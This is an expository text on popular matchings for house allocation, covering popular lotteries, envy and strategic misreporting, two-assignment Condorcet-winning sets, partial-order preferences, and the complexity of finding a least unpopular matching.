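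Game theory explains why a popular lottery always exists. In the relevant game, two players each name an assignment, and the one whose assignment wins the vote receives the difference in votes from the other. Because the game is symmetric, John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each player can choose at random so that she loses nothing on average, whatever her opponent does. The probabilities she uses form a popular lottery.

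Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find a popular lottery quickly, even though the number of assignments grows very fast. The average votes depend only on each agent's probability of getting each house, so n agents and n houses require only n² numbers.

A popular lottery resolves the choice only before the draw. If the draw produces (a, b, c), agents 2 and 3 still prefer (c, a, b) and would win a vote to replace the result, so the group has to agree in advance to accept any outcome.

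Brandt, Hofbauer and Suderland worked out all the popular lotteries for agents with identical rankings. If the number of agents is odd, every popular lottery gives each agent the same chance of getting each house. If it is even, there are infinitely many popular lotteries, and some treat the agents very differently. For example, when four agents all rank the houses a, b, c, d, a coin toss between (a, c, b, d) and (c, a, d, b) is popular. Agents 1 and 2 each get either a or c, while agents 3 and 4 each get either b or d, so agents 3 and 4 would prefer the first two agents' chances. The group can rule this out by also requiring equal treatment, which the uniform lottery satisfies.

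For other profiles, envy can be unavoidable. Brandt, Hofbauer and Suderland give the following example with five agents.

| Agent | Ranking | Chances in every popular lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | a, b, c, d, e | 1/3 each for a, b and c |
| 4 | d, a, b, c, e | at least 2/3 for d, otherwise e |
| 5 | a, d, b, e, c | at most 1/3 for d, otherwise e |

Agents 4 and 5 both prefer d to e, but agent 4 is at least twice as likely to get d. Agent 5 therefore envies agent 4, however strong or weak her preferences are. Agent 4's chance of d must be at least 2/3, because otherwise the lottery would lose to the assignment in which agent 5 gets d, agent 4 gets c, and the other three share a, b and e.

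An agent can also gain by lying about her preferences when the organisers use a popular lottery. In an example with seven agents, one agent ranks the houses a, d, f, g, b, e, c. If she is honest, every popular lottery gives her f with probability at most 1/2 and otherwise g. If she claims that f is her favourite and g her last choice, every popular lottery gives her f with probability at least 3/5 and otherwise g. She prefers f to g, so the lie helps her whichever popular lottery the organisers choose.

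Both examples extend to larger markets if each added agent brings a new house and ranks it first. So no rule that always selects a popular lottery can avoid such envy with five or more agents, or such rewards for lying with seven or more. Under stricter definitions of envy-freeness and honesty, the conflicts already appear with three agents.

Other lotteries do better on these points. Under random serial dictatorship, the agents choose houses in a random order, and nobody can gain by lying. The probabilistic serial rule is free of envy. But neither always produces a popular lottery, so the result can lose a vote. A group therefore has to decide whether it cares more about majority support or about protecting individuals from envy and manipulation.

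### Two assignments together

Suppose the three agents with identical rankings select two assignments, (a, c, b) and (c, a, b), instead of one. In a vote against a rival, each agent counts the better of her two houses, so agents 1 and 2 both count a, and agent 3 counts b.

Only agent 3 could do better under a rival, by getting a. Agents 1 and 2 would then have to take b and c, so both would vote against that rival. The pair therefore beats (b, c, a) and (c, b, a) by two votes to one. In each of the other four assignments, somebody is worse off than with the pair and nobody is better off, so the pair beats those too.

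A set of alternatives that never loses such a vote is called a weakly Condorcet-winning set. If it has only one member, that member is a weak Condorcet winner. Connor and colleagues proved in 2025 that when houses are being assigned, there is always such a set with at most two assignments, even if agents are indifferent between some houses or have different numbers of votes. Kavitha and colleagues independently found the same limit for agents with equal votes and showed how it follows from Pareto optimality.

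A pair of assignments is Pareto-optimal if no other pair gives someone a better best house without giving someone else a worse one. Kavitha and colleagues prove that such a pair never loses.

If we ignore each agent's worse house, everyone has one house and each house has at most two holders. Suppose Ann prefers a rival assignment because it gives her Bob's house. Someone else, say Carol, must also hold that house, because otherwise Ann could join Bob there and the pair of assignments would not be Pareto-optimal. The rival assignment gives the house only to Ann, so Bob and Carol must both move. Each of them is either worse off, or better off and displaces two more people in the same way.

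Nobody can be displaced twice, because each person holds only one house and the rival gives that house to only one person. The displacements also can't form a cycle of people who all gain, because those people could then improve the pair by taking their new houses within it. The displacements therefore form a tree in which everyone who gains displaces two others and every branch ends with someone who loses. For example, if Ann displaces Bob and Carol, and Bob displaces two others, two people gain and three lose. Such a tree always has one more loser than gainers, so more people vote against the rival than for it.

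With only one assignment, each person who gains displaces just one other, so a long chain of people can gain at the expense of the one person at the end. This is how n agents with identical rankings can vote n − 1 to one to replace any assignment.

If all rankings are strict, a Pareto-optimal pair beats every rival outright, unless everyone can get her favourite house at once. Such a pair is easy to find by making two copies of every house and having the agents take turns choosing one copy each. In the three-agent market, agents 1 and 2 take the two copies of a, and agent 3 takes b. Each assignment in the pair contains one copy of a, and any agent without a chosen house in that assignment gets an unused one.

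The argument holds only if agents accept every house or may go without one. If agents accept only some houses and everyone must receive one, a Pareto-optimal pair can lose.

Only one assignment can be carried out, so selecting two doesn't tell the agents where to live. The result is more useful as a statement about capacity. If every house had room for two agents, some allocation would never lose to an assignment in the original market. Houses are hard to duplicate, but a university that assigns students to courses could add seats. Doubling every capacity is often more than necessary. In the three-agent market, one more place in house a is enough.

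When voters rank candidates strictly, some elections need three winners to ensure that no majority prefers another candidate to all of them. Charikar and others proved in 2025 that six winners are always enough, and Song and others then lowered the limit to five. According to Kavitha and colleagues, it was still unknown in February 2026 whether the smallest number that is always enough is three, four or five.

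Selfish preferences over houses therefore make a single winner very unlikely in a large market, but they ensure that two assignments are enough. Connor and colleagues show that two matchings are also enough for roommates with strict rankings and equal votes. With ties or unequal votes, some cases might need three.

### If agents cannot compare every pair of houses

The limit of two depends on agents being able to rank the houses, at least with ties. Suppose someone prefers the largest apartment to the smallest but is indifferent between the medium one and each of the others. Her preferences are not a ranking, even one with ties, because a ranking would require her to be indifferent between the largest and the smallest too. Preferences that don't have to meet this requirement are called partial orders.

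If three agents all have these preferences, there isn't even a Pareto-optimal assignment, as Kavitha and colleagues show. Suppose the agent in the smallest apartment moves to the largest, the agent in the largest moves to the medium one, and the agent in the medium one moves to the smallest. The first agent gains, and the other two don't notice a difference. After three such changes, everyone is back where she started.

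More agents may need more assignments. Suppose seven agents share seven apartments: one large, two medium and four small. Everyone prefers the large one to the small ones and is indifferent in every other comparison. Two assignments can give at most six agents a large or medium apartment, so at least one agent has a small one in both. A third assignment can give her the large apartment and move the agents who had it into the medium ones. Against either of the first two, one agent votes for the third assignment and nobody votes against it, so two assignments are not enough.

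With 111 agents, a market of this kind can require 11 assignments. For n agents, the number required can grow like √n, but it never exceeds √(2n), rounded up. Kavitha and colleagues also prove that when preferences are partial orders, deciding whether two assignments are enough in a given market is NP-complete.

### The smallest possible defeat

A group that wants a single assignment rather than a lottery can choose one whose worst defeat is as small as possible. McCutchen's unpopularity factor measures a defeat by the ratio of votes for the rival assignment to votes against it, while the unpopularity margin uses the difference. When three agents rank three houses identically, every assignment has a factor of 2 and a margin of 1, so neither measure helps the group choose.

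If the agents' rankings differ, these measures can separate reasonable assignments from poor ones. In the earlier four-agent market without a weak Condorcet winner, agent 1 ranks the houses a, b, c, d; agent 2 ranks them a, b, d, c; agent 3 ranks them a, d, b, c; and agent 4 ranks them d, c, b, a.

| Assignment | Rival that inflicts its worst defeat | Agents who prefer the rival | Agents who prefer the assignment | Factor | Margin |
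|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b, d, c) | (c, b, a, d) | 3 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (b, d, a, c) | (a, b, c, d) | 1, 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both assignments are Pareto-optimal, but the first is less unpopular. No assignment in this market is less unpopular than the first, because the unpopularity factor of a Pareto-optimal assignment is always a whole number and only popular assignments have a factor of 1 or less.

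For a given assignment, a computer can find both measures quickly. To calculate the unpopularity factor, McCutchen imagines the occupant of one house leaving and counts how many people could then move up, each into the house the previous person left. In (b, d, a, c), if agent 3 leaves a, agent 1 can move from b to a, agent 2 from d to b, and agent 4 from c to d, so three people gain and one loses. The factor is the largest such count for any house.

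Finding the matching with the smallest factor or margin is much harder. McCutchen proved that both problems are NP-hard, even with strict rankings, so a fast method for either would give a fast method for every NP-complete problem. The proof uses markets in which people list only some of the positions. It translates a logical formula into people's preferences, so that who gets certain contested positions determines which statements in the formula are true. A matching with an unpopularity factor of 2 exists only if the whole formula can be made true. The test based on first choices and s-houses quickly determines whether a matching with a factor of at most 1 exists, but no fast method is known for a factor of at most 2.
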